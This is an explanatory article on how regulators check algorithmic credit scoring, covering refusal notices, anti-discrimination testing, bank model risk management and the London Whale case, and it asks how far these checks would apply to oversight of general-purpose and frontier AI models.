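# How regulators audit algorithmic credit decisions, and what carries over to frontier AI oversight

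## What do regulators check when a model decides who gets credit?

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. In the United States, it began at large retail stores and finance companies in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers relied on it. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) found that a score may support a loan officer's judgement or be the sole basis for the decision.

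Regulators have had decades to work out how to check models that make decisions about people. They rely on four kinds of check: the reasons a lender gives to people it refuses, the controls a bank keeps over its own models, statistical tests for discrimination, and examination by bank supervisors. Whether each would work on today's large AI models, or on the companies that build them, depends on what it checks and the assumptions behind it.

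### One application, from data to decision

To build a credit model, a developer collects a sample of past credit accounts, sorts them into those that borrowers repaid ("goods") and those that went wrong ("bads"), and adds what a lender could have known about each account when it was opened. Bads are scarce, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them. The developer then turns the raw records into characteristics, such as the share of available credit that a borrower is using, and divides each one into bands, such as above 90 percent, 50 to 90 percent, and below 50 percent. Credit records can yield hundreds of characteristics, but many of them overlap, so a typical model kept only eight to fifteen at the time of the Federal Reserve's study.

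A technique called logistic regression finds the weight for each band that best fits the record of who repaid. It estimates the logarithm of the odds of repayment:

ln(chance of repayment ÷ chance of default) = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the applicant falls in a given band and 0 if not, each w is the weight of that band, and a is a constant. Because the weights add up, the builder can convert them into points, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points. A strong result on one characteristic can make up for a weak result on another. The older manual systems often used hurdles, and an applicant who failed one could be rejected before anyone looked at the rest. Before a lender uses the model, the builder tests it on a "hold-out" sample, data kept back from the estimation, to see whether it still separates goods from bads.

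Suppose someone applies for a credit card (the figures here are invented). The lender gets her borrowing history from a credit-reporting agency. The model gives her many points for two years without a late payment, fewer for using 72 percent of her existing credit limits, and fewer still for having opened three accounts since the spring. Her total is 640. Among past borrowers with that score, one in twenty defaulted, so her estimated chance of default is 5 percent.

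After the model estimates the risk, the lender has to choose a cut-off score. If a repaid account earns it $400 and a default costs it $9,600, it breaks even when 4 percent of accounts default, because 0.96 × $400 equals 0.04 × $9,600. At 5 percent, it loses an average of $100 per account. So it sets its cut-off a little above 640 and refuses her, although it estimates that she would very probably repay. A lender with a lower cost of default might have accepted her. The Federal Reserve found no universal threshold for acceptable risk. Each lender chooses which scores to accept, and at which scores the interest rate changes, according to its business strategy.

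Credit scores sharply separate borrowers by risk. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, reported in the 2000s that about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among those scoring 760 or more. But a regulator who checked only the score's accuracy would miss much of what happened to the applicant above, because the lender also made business decisions to rely on the score and where to set the cut-off.

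### The laws and the agencies

Two federal statutes matter most. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also requires them to give specific reasons when they take "adverse action" (a refusal of credit or an unfavorable change in its terms). Regulation B sets out the detailed rules under the act. Since July 2026 it has no longer treated a neutral practice with unequal effects as discrimination, and opponents are challenging that change in court, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer advocacy group. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs the records that credit-reporting agencies hold. Its notice requirements also apply to employers, landlords and insurers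 who use those records against someone.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and is the main federal regulator for consumer finance. It supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, and the larger firms in some other markets. Three other federal agencies also oversee banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks. They enforce consumer law at the smaller banks and are responsible for checking that banks are sound, which gives them a separate reason to care about a bad credit model. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce some of the same laws, as the CFPB (2024) set out in a circular on refusal notices, and so can state attorneys general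 and state regulators. Every state except Mississippi also has its own credit discrimination laws, by NCLC's count.

The CFPB has done far less supervision and enforcement since February 2025, when its acting directors ordered staff to stop nearly all work. Over the following year it opened two new enforcement investigations, according to *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, and its examiners were due to begin new examinations only in May 2026. Sheppard Mullin's *CFPB Signals Sharp Reduction in Oversight Amid Shift to Virtual Exams*, relying on press reports, puts the number planned for 2026 at fewer than 70. Earlier years averaged hundreds of "supervisory events", which may not be the same unit, but the drop is large on any count. By September 2026 the administration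 had paused a plan to dismiss most of the staff so that a new director, then awaiting a Senate vote, could consider it, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The statutes remain in place, as do the bank regulators and the states, but the CFPB's legal powers are a poor guide to how often it examines a lender's model.

### Supervision, enforcement and audit

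People use the word "auditing" for several activities that differ in who does them and what power stands behind them.

Supervision is continuing oversight by officials who can see inside a firm and use judgement about when to step in. Its main tool is the examination, an inspection with access to the firm's records, staff and systems that doesn't require a complaint or suspicion. In *Credit scoring*, Braunstein (2010), then head of consumer affairs at the Federal Reserve, described these examinations to a congressional subcommittee. Examiners checked every factor in a bank's scoring system to make sure that none was forbidden, such as race, and considered whether any might be a proxy for a forbidden one. If a factor looked doubtful, they could ask how much it helped to predict default and whether another could replace it. They then looked at how the bank used the score and whether it did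 so consistently. Examinations for soundness instead checked whether the model drew on historical data, measured the risk of default, and produced results that held steady over time and across a wide range of borrowers.

Enforcement begins with a suspected breach of the law and can end in an order to stop the practice, compensate customers or pay a penalty. Supervision may lead to enforcement if an examiner finds a violation. But a supervisor can also raise a weakness with a bank before it harms anyone, which a prosecutor ordinarily cannot do.

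In a third-party audit, someone outside both the firm and the government tests the model. The auditor has only the access that a contract or law provides, and no power of its own to make the firm change anything. The 2007 study illustrates how much an audit depends on access. Some people who commented on the study's plans wanted "disparate impact audits" of the main commercial scoring models, which would test whether the models disadvantaged particular groups. To go beyond the model builders' own analyses, an auditor would have needed each model's original data and all of its weights. It would also have needed the race and sex of the people in that data, but the builders generally worked with samples from which names and Social Security numbers had already been removed.

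The Federal Reserve judged that it could examine one or two of the models lenders were using at most, and dropped the idea. It instead built its own scoring model from the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people, matched with demographic data from the Social Security Administration. This let it study how scoring tends to work for different groups, but it could not reach a definitive conclusion about any particular model that lenders were using. A private auditor who depends on a firm's goodwill should expect more difficulty than a central bank with a mandate from Congress.

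### Four questions about one refusal

The lender must tell the applicant with 640 points the principal reasons for her refusal, meaning the main factors that actually led to it. This is the only one of the four checks that gives the applicant any information.

Her letter may be accurate even if the model behind it is poor. A bank checks whether an estimate like her 5 percent is sound through model risk management, the system it uses to list, test, approve, monitor and limit its models. The bank does most of this work itself, and federal regulators offer principles for it in guidance they rewrote in April 2026. The aim is to find out whether the model works as intended and whether the people who rely on it know where it stops working.

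A model can also predict well and still refuse one group far more often than another. A single denial letter wouldn't reveal this, so regulators test for discrimination by comparing results across many applicants. They check whether a protected characteristic such as race or sex made a difference, either because the lender treated people differently because of it or because a neutral rule disadvantaged one group more without sufficient justification.

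Examination is the check on the other three. An examiner can read the letters, model files and test results together to find out whether the bank follows its own policies.

### What it would mean to carry the checks over to AI

All four were developed for models built to do one job. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, from summarising a bank statement to writing software. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The company that builds a model is its developer, and the organisation that uses it for a particular purpose is its deployer. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both, while a lender that uses a commercial language model to assess applications is only the deployer and can inspect only part of the model.

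The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two federal bank regulators, excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It calls them "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls.

Regulators could carry the credit checks over to frontier AI in two ways. They could apply them to a general-purpose model that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or a flat. The harm then falls on an identifiable person, and the deployer who made the decision can be asked about it. Regulators could also apply the checks to the developer of a frontier model whose failures could harm the public at large, for instance by helping someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. Those victims may never have heard of the developer,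 and nobody has made a decision about them that could be explained. A letter of reasons is useful to a rejected tenant but not to a town whose water plant hackers have shut down, though regular inspection of the developer might help the town.

Credit models are also unusually convenient things to check. Their task is fixed: the usual FICO score ranks people by the chance that they will fall seriously behind on any credit account, typically over the next 18 to 24 months, and does nothing else. The outcome is measurable, because borrowers either fall behind or do not, and the lender finds out in a couple of years. (It finds out only about the people it accepted. Nobody will learn whether the applicant with 640 points would have repaid this loan.)

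A regulated firm is responsible for both the task and the outcome, even when it bought the model from someone else. Braunstein told the subcommittee that lenders remained responsible for third-party scoring systems, and that examiners with questions about such a system sent the lender to its supplier for answers. In its 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve still expects banks to validate the models they buy, but acknowledges that a supplier may not share the code, data or method.

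A general-purpose model may lack all three features. If a landlord, a hospital and a software company use the same model, there is no single task to test it against. If it ranks job applicants, an employer may wait years to learn whether it ranked them well, and people may never agree on what counts as a good ranking. The developer knows the most about the model but is usually not a bank, so bank examiners don't supervise it.

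## What must a lender tell a person it turns down?

In the United States, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons in a refusal letter. If a credit report counted against the applicant, section 615(a) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, which lenders often put on the same sheet as the reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, contains much of the practical detail.

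### What goes in the letter

Adverse action includes outright refusals and offers of credit on substantially worse terms than the applicant asked for, unless she accepts the offer. The lender must also notify a customer if it closes her account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that kind. The CFPB also treats some informal enquiries as refused applications, for example when someone asks a mortgage lender whether she would qualify and it tells her that it would refuse her because of a bankruptcy on her record.

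Once the lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, and she doesn't accept, it has 90 days from the offer to notify her. It can avoid sending a second letter by including its reasons for denying the original request with the counteroffer. A lender can cite an incomplete application as its reason for refusal only if it didn't have enough information to decide.

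The notice must be in writing and include the action taken, the lender's name and address, a statement of the law against credit discrimination, and the name of the federal agency responsible for the lender. The lender must also either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, so an applicant who doesn't ask may never see them. She has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

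The reasons a lender gives must be specific, and they must be the principal reasons for the denial. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The lender has to name factors that it "actually considered or scored", and it can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, just because the factor looks odd. The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB considers that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

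The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If she passed the scoring stage and a loan officer refused her, the letter must give the officer's reasons. If her score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal and the officer then refused her, the letter must give reasons from both the score and the officer's review. Lenders that automatically refuse applicants for a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must name that fact.

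The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of disclosures when information in a consumer report contributed to the decision. The lender must name the company that supplied the report and say that this company didn't make the decision. It must also tell the applicant that she can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must give her the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see her file).

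Disclosing the key factors that lowered an applicant's credit score, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, does not satisfy the lender's duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give its reasons for turning her down. Her score might be lower because of an old late payment, while the lender refused her because her income wouldn't cover the loan. The same letter can then correctly give one list of factors for the score and a different list of reasons for the refusal.

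Her rights also depend on how the lender got a record. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. She gets the full set of disclosures if the history came from a reporting agency, but if it came directly from her landlord, the act gives her only the right to ask what kind of information it was.

### Three purposes

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives three purposes for the statement of reasons. The statement helps prevent and expose discrimination, because the lender has to commit to an explanation. It also lets applicants correct mistakes and shows them how they could improve their standing.

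Each of these purposes requires different information. Exposing discrimination requires the lender's real reason, even if the applicant can do nothing about it, so that an investigator can check whether the lender approved other people with the same weakness. To correct a mistake, the applicant needs to know which record the lender relied on and who supplied it. If a late payment on her file belongs to somebody with a similar name, she won't find it from the words "payment record", but she might from the free copy of her credit report. To improve her chances next time, she needs to know what to change and by how much, and neither law requires the lender to work that out for her.

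### Picking the reasons from a scorecard

A lender that uses a traditional scorecard can find the principal reasons by arithmetic. In one of the two acceptable methods the commentary describes, the lender compares the refused applicant's score on each factor with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. The principal reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

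Take an invented scorecard with four characteristics and a cut-off of 250 points. The refused applicant scores 215.

| Characteristic | Average of applicants who just passed | Refused applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| Length of history | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Payment record | 65 | 90 | −25 |
| Total | 255 | 215 | 40 |

The lender's letter should list her credit use first, then the length of her credit history, then perhaps her recent inquiries. Her payment record is better than that of people who passed, so it isn't a reason for the denial. The first reason is also useful to her, because she missed the cut-off by 35 points and paying down her cards could raise her score by that much.

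The other method compares her with all applicants, including those the lender refused. Suppose they average 50 points for credit use, 70 for length of history, 60 for inquiries and 55 for payment record. She now falls short by 20 points on credit use, 25 on length of history and 10 on inquiries, so length of history becomes the main reason. The scorecard, the applicant and the decision are the same, but the main reason is now one she can change only by waiting. Regulation B allows the lender to send either letter.

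So even a simple model has no single correct list of reasons. But because the scorecard adds up separate points, everyone can agree on how many points she got for each factor. The two methods differ only in whom they compare her with.

### When two faults count only together

Newer credit models often don't keep the factors separate. A boosted-tree model, for example, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. A tree can treat one factor differently depending on another, so heavy use of credit might raise the predicted risk for someone who has just begun to borrow but not for someone with a 20-year record.

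Suppose a model takes 40 points off an applicant's score when she has both high credit use and a short credit history, and nothing when she has only one of the two. How many of the 40 points are due to her credit use?

A common way to answer is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint gain among the players. To apply it here, an analyst starts from a clean file and adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fault costs at the moment of its arrival. With two faults there are two orders. If credit use comes first it costs nothing, and if it comes second it costs 40:

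Shapley value of credit use = ½ × 0 + ½ × 40 = 20

Short history gets 20 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full 40. SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, is based on this idea.

But an applicant who fixes either fault gets back all 40 points, because the penalty applies only when both are present. An applicant with an otherwise clean file who has only one fault loses nothing. The figures of 20, 40 and 0 are all correct because they measure different things: each fault's share of the penalty, the points regained by fixing one fault, and the points lost for having one fault alone.

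The choice can change what the letter says. If the same applicant also has a third fault, too many recent inquiries, it lowers her score by 30 points whatever else is in her file. A clean file then scores 285 and hers scores 215, and the cut-off is again 250.

| Fault | Shapley value | Points regained by removing it | Points lost if it were the only fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 20 | 40 | 0 |
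| Short history | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Recent inquiries | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Recent inquiries are the leading reason the lender refused the applicant, as measured by Shapley value. If she waits for them to drop off her file and reapplies, she will score 245 and the lender will refuse her again. If she lowers her credit use instead, she will score 255 and pass.

The commentary permits any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two comparisons. Both comparisons assume that each factor has its own points, but in this model credit use and history don't have their own. The lender therefore has to choose a column itself, and it doesn't have to tell the applicant which one it chose.

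### Do explanation tools find the real reasons?

FinRegLab, a non-profit that tests new technology in finance, ran a large evaluation of tools that explain a model's predictions, with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains that a lender needs to know what drives a model's prediction for one applicant, for particular groups, and overall. Its *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) reports that the researchers tested products from seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several open-source tools. Some tools gave reliable information even about complex models, but none was the best at every task, so a lender can't assume that buying one meets its legal duty.

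*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper from the same project, shows that correctly identifying what drives a model's results can still be a poor guide to changing them. Blattner, Stark and colleagues asked whether lenders could use the tools to build fairer models. Removing the features the tools identified as drivers of unequal results did not make the models fairer, and it often made their predictions much worse. Overlapping features are a likely cause, since a model can recover much of the information in a removed feature from the others. An applicant who changes one item in her file may face a similar problem.

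Since complex models are hard to explain, regulators could require simple ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers a regulator who can't take in the whole of a lender's model and whose aims differ from the lender's, such as wanting smaller gaps between groups. The regulator can either restrict the lender to models simple enough to understand completely, or allow a complex model and regulate a simplified description of it. The paper finds that the first option is better only when the regulator's and lender's aims are far apart or when simple models lose little accuracy.

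They then tried this on credit records. Their simulated lender built a boosted-tree score from more than 500 features and over 200,000 borrowers, and they measured the results on borrowers they had held back. The regulator saw only a linear regression that summarised the score in a few variables. Without regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. When the regulator policed a summary chosen to describe the score's average behaviour, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. With a summary built around the variables most closely related to group differences, it fell close to zero. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse.

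The figures probably overstate how well the method works, because no real lender was trying to outwit the regulator in this exercise. The design finding, that a summary works best when its author knows what the reader is worried about, is more robust. The regulator in the experiment had one worry at a time, but a refusal letter has to serve three purposes with one short list.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argued that listing a few features as the reasons for a denial helps an applicant only if several unchecked assumptions hold. She must be able to change the feature in real life without side effects. If her letter cites low income and she moves to a better-paid job, she may lose points for having been in the job for only a month. The model must also stay the same until she reapplies,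 but lenders often replace their models.

Ranking the reasons also requires a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to weigh $5,000 of income against a year of credit history. A lender could scale each factor by its statistical spread, but that doesn't measure how hard each change would be for this applicant. To give her better advice, the lender would have to learn more about her life, which would reduce her privacy.

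Their most serious objection is that the lender has the power to choose which explanation to give. The same decision usually has many true but partial explanations, and the lender could favour reasons that are easy to defend or that reveal least about its model. This objection weakens the letter as a check on discrimination, while the others mainly weaken it as advice. A regulator could partly address it by making lenders settle on one method in advance and apply it to everyone, since an examiner could then rerun the calculation. Lenders could still choose a convenient method at the start.

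### Two circulars, since withdrawn

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB under its previous leadership concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. A lender could not excuse itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements*, an analysis for the financial industry, noted that the lender also could not pass the duty to give reasons to the model's supplier.

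In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB told lenders that use its sample form not to tick the nearest reason on the checklist if it isn't the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not good enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the letter may need to give the type of shop, its location or the goods she bought. The second example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of reducing limits for customers who used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

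Lenders' advocates objected that the bureau was making new law, a complaint summed up in the title of a Law360 article, *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*. The objection had some merit. The official commentary lets a lender name a factor without explaining it, and the official sample form contains the kind of broad phrases that the bureau was now criticising. The bureau can also issue a circular without the public consultation required for a regulation.

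The bureau's position on accuracy was well supported, however, because the commentary on the sample forms already warned lenders not to tick the closest reason if it wasn't the one they had used. The bureau's demand for detail about shops and goods went further. Its main support in the existing rules was a modest example, in which a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

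In May 2025 the bureau's new leadership withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB made the industry's complaint in general terms, arguing that much of the guidance was inconsistent with the statutes and imposed burdens without proper rulemaking. It did not single out either circular, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". It has since archived the 2023 circular on its website.

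NCLC (2025) pointed out that the withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary unchanged, and that courts can still find the reasoning in a withdrawn document persuasive. A lender that gives a false reason still breaks the law. But the bureau has announced that it will give low priority to enforcement against firms that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

### How European law differs

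The European Union's general data protection law, the GDPR, applies to credit decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's AI Act also has rules for credit scoring.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have partly clarified what these phrases mean. The first, *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), concerned a woman in Germany who could not get a loan after a poor report from SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

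If the court had accepted this, she would have had no one to demand an explanation from, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, hadn't made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the scoring company comes under Article 22.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), concerned what the company then has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company might tell her how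 far different data would have led to a different result. In the example above, the column of points regained by removing each fault shows this.

It also ruled that a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

A US lender must send a rejected applicant a notice within 30 days, without being asked, but it can only name the factors behind the decision. A European applicant has to ask and normally gets a reply within a month, but she can expect some account of how her data produced the result. This right covers phone contracts as well as loans, but it depends on the decision being automated. Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies if a loan officer truly makes the decision and gives the score little weight, whereas a US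 lender must give its reasons whether a model or a person turned the applicant down.

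## How do banks test and control their own models?

For 15 years, US banks based their model testing and controls on one text, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Fed issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In 2017 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it with small changes as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, but banks had built their testing teams and routines around it, and the new text keeps most of its main ideas.

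### Error, misuse and effective challenge

Under SR 11-7, a model was any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into a numerical estimate. The inputs could be expert opinion, as long as the output was a number. Credit scorecards and the formulas banks use to price bonds or forecast their losses in a recession all qualified.

The regulators saw two main sources of model risk. The first is error, such as when a programmer codes a missing income as zero or a developer estimates the weights from years in which hardly anyone lost a job. The second is misuse of a model that works, such as when a bank applies a scorecard built for credit cards to car loans. A bank can also misuse a model without choosing to, when customers or markets change and the model stays the same.

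The main defence is "effective challenge", critical review of a model by people who can find its limits and get it changed. In the FDIC text, this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and the bank rewards them for careful criticism. They need to understand both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. They also need enough authority, rank and support from senior managers to make the bank act on what they find.

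The regulators warned banks against leaving the testing of a model to the people who use it every day. Users tend to question results that hurt them and accept results that help them. A credit card manager with a sales target will soon complain about a scorecard that rejects too many applicants, but has little reason to complain about one that rejects too few.

### One scorecard, from purpose to retirement

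In an invented example, a bank wants a scorecard for a new credit card. The developer first writes down the scorecard's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant will fall 90 days behind on payments within 24 months. She then has to show that her data suit that purpose. If all her past accounts came from branch customers and the bank plans to sell the card online, she must record the mismatch and consider how it could affect the estimates. She compares her method with alternatives, tests extreme inputs, and notes where the scorecard performs badly. Her documentation should let someone who has never seen the model understand how it works and what it assumes.

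The bank then has the scorecard examined by a validator who had no part in building it and no stake in its approval. Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts: conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To judge conceptual soundness, or whether the model's design makes sense, the validator reviews the choice of characteristics and the evidence for each. He also changes the inputs slightly to see how far the score moves. He finds that an applicant who uses 49 percent of her credit limits scores 22 points more than one who uses 51 percent. Some jump is unavoidable where one band ends and the next begins, but 22 points can decide an application, so he asks the developer for narrower bands.

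If a validator finds serious faults, the bank should hold the model back or restrict it tightly until the developer fixes them, and reject it if she can't. In this case the validator approves the revised scorecard, but only for credit limits up to $5,000, because the data contain few larger accounts. The bank adds the scorecard to its model inventory, a list of all the models it is using, is developing or has recently retired. The entry gives the scorecard's purpose, its inputs, the $5,000 restriction, the people responsible, the validation dates, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid.

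Ongoing monitoring begins when the scorecard goes into use. Staff check that the incoming data are accurate and that nobody has changed the code without approval. They compare the scorecard's results with a benchmark, such as a score from a commercial supplier. A large gap calls for an investigation, though the benchmark may be wrong. They also study overrides, when a loan officer sets aside the scorecard's result. If officers often approve people the scorecard would refuse, and those people repay, the officers are probably seeing something the scorecard misses.

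Outcomes analysis compares the scorecard's estimates with what borrowers later did. The full comparison takes two years, so the bank also watches early signs, such as the share of customers who miss one of their first three payments.

After 24 months the bank can run a back-test, which compares the forecasts with results from a period that the developer didn't use to build the model. Say the scorecard gave 2,000 accepted applicants a 3 percent chance of default. The bank should expect 60 defaults, give or take some luck. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is:

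√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

The count should therefore fall between about 45 and 75 in 95 percent of cases. The bank counts 84.

If a repaid account earns the bank $400 and a default costs it $9,600, as in the earlier example, the difference turned an expected profit of $100 on each of these accounts into a loss of $20.

The validator now has to find out why. Borrowers don't default independently, because a recession or factory closure hits many of them at once. The true range is therefore wider than 45 to 75, and the model may be decent even though the bank had a bad couple of years. The validator checks the other score ranges. If defaults are about 40 percent above forecast in all of them, the scorecard still ranks applicants in the right order, and the bank can recalibrate it by raising the estimates. If applicants with low scores repaid better than applicants with high ones, the bank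 probably needs a new model.

The bank never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, so a scorecard that wrongly refuses thousands of good borrowers could pass this test every time.

Before switching to an adjusted scorecard, the bank should run a parallel test, comparing both versions' forecasts with the same real outcomes. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one. The bank keeps the retired version in its inventory for a time. SR 11-7 also called for a review of every model at least once a year.

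### Boards, auditors and suppliers

Under SR 11-7, a bank's board of directors was ultimately responsible for model risk. The board had to make sure the risk stayed within limits it would tolerate, and it delegated the daily work to senior managers, who reported back. The business unit that used a model owned it and answered for its performance. Separate control staff could restrict the model's use.

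Internal auditors reviewed the validation process rather than repeating the validators' calculations. They checked whether validation happened on time, whether the model inventory was complete, and whether the validators had the skill and standing to object. A complete inventory also helps a bank see where several models depend on the same data or assumption and could fail together.

Many banks buy their scorecards. SR 11-7 told them to get evidence from the supplier showing how it had built and tested the model and where the model worked poorly. A bank that couldn't see the code had to rely more on changing the inputs, comparing the results with other models, and tracking what happened to its own customers. It also needed a plan in case the supplier went out of business or withdrew the product.

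### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model under SR 11-7 less than a year after the guidance was issued. The bank's chief investment office had built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Rival traders nicknamed the London trader behind them the "London Whale". The bank limited the office's trading partly by capping its value-at-risk, or VaR, defined here as the loss the office should exceed on only one trading day in 20.

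In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office was over its risk limit. On January 30, the bank's model reviewers approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model, and the office's measured risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office's actual risk had not fallen, and its traders kept adding to their positions.

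JPMorgan's own task force later traced part of the drop to a spreadsheet error. The modeller meant to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet would have given 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 percent. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was.

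The reviewers knew that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand. They approved the model anyway, expecting the office that wanted it to automate the process, but the office didn't. They also asked for only limited back-testing, and the office was pressing them to hurry.

In February, another risk gauge projected that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades, and a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The size of the projection was a reason to investigate, even though the gauge was bound to give a different figure from VaR because it looked a year ahead and VaR looked one day ahead. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

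The positions caused those losses, but the model removed a limit that had been pressing the traders to cut back. SR 11-7 had warned about most of what went wrong. It called spreadsheets "particularly prone to model risk", described how to back-test VaR, and cautioned that users seldom challenge a result that suits them. JPMorgan had a review procedure, but its reviewers didn't use it to stop a model that the traders wanted.

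### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a much shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), also numbered OCC Bulletin 2026-13. In the bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

Effective challenge and the three parts of validation survive, but much else is narrower or looser.

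| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method based on statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only "complex" methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory; no simple arithmetic or fixed rules without such theory |
| Harm | Financial loss, poor decisions, damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
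| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Board of directors | Ultimately responsible | No specific duties |

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the size threshold as rising from $1 billion to $30 billion. The $1 billion figure comes from the FDIC's 2017 version, but the Fed's original letter covered every bank it supervised. SR 26-2 may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many models or on complex ones.

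A scorecard built by regression should still count as a model, though a bank might argue that it isn't "complex". A fixed rule to refuse anyone with a recent bankruptcy probably doesn't count.

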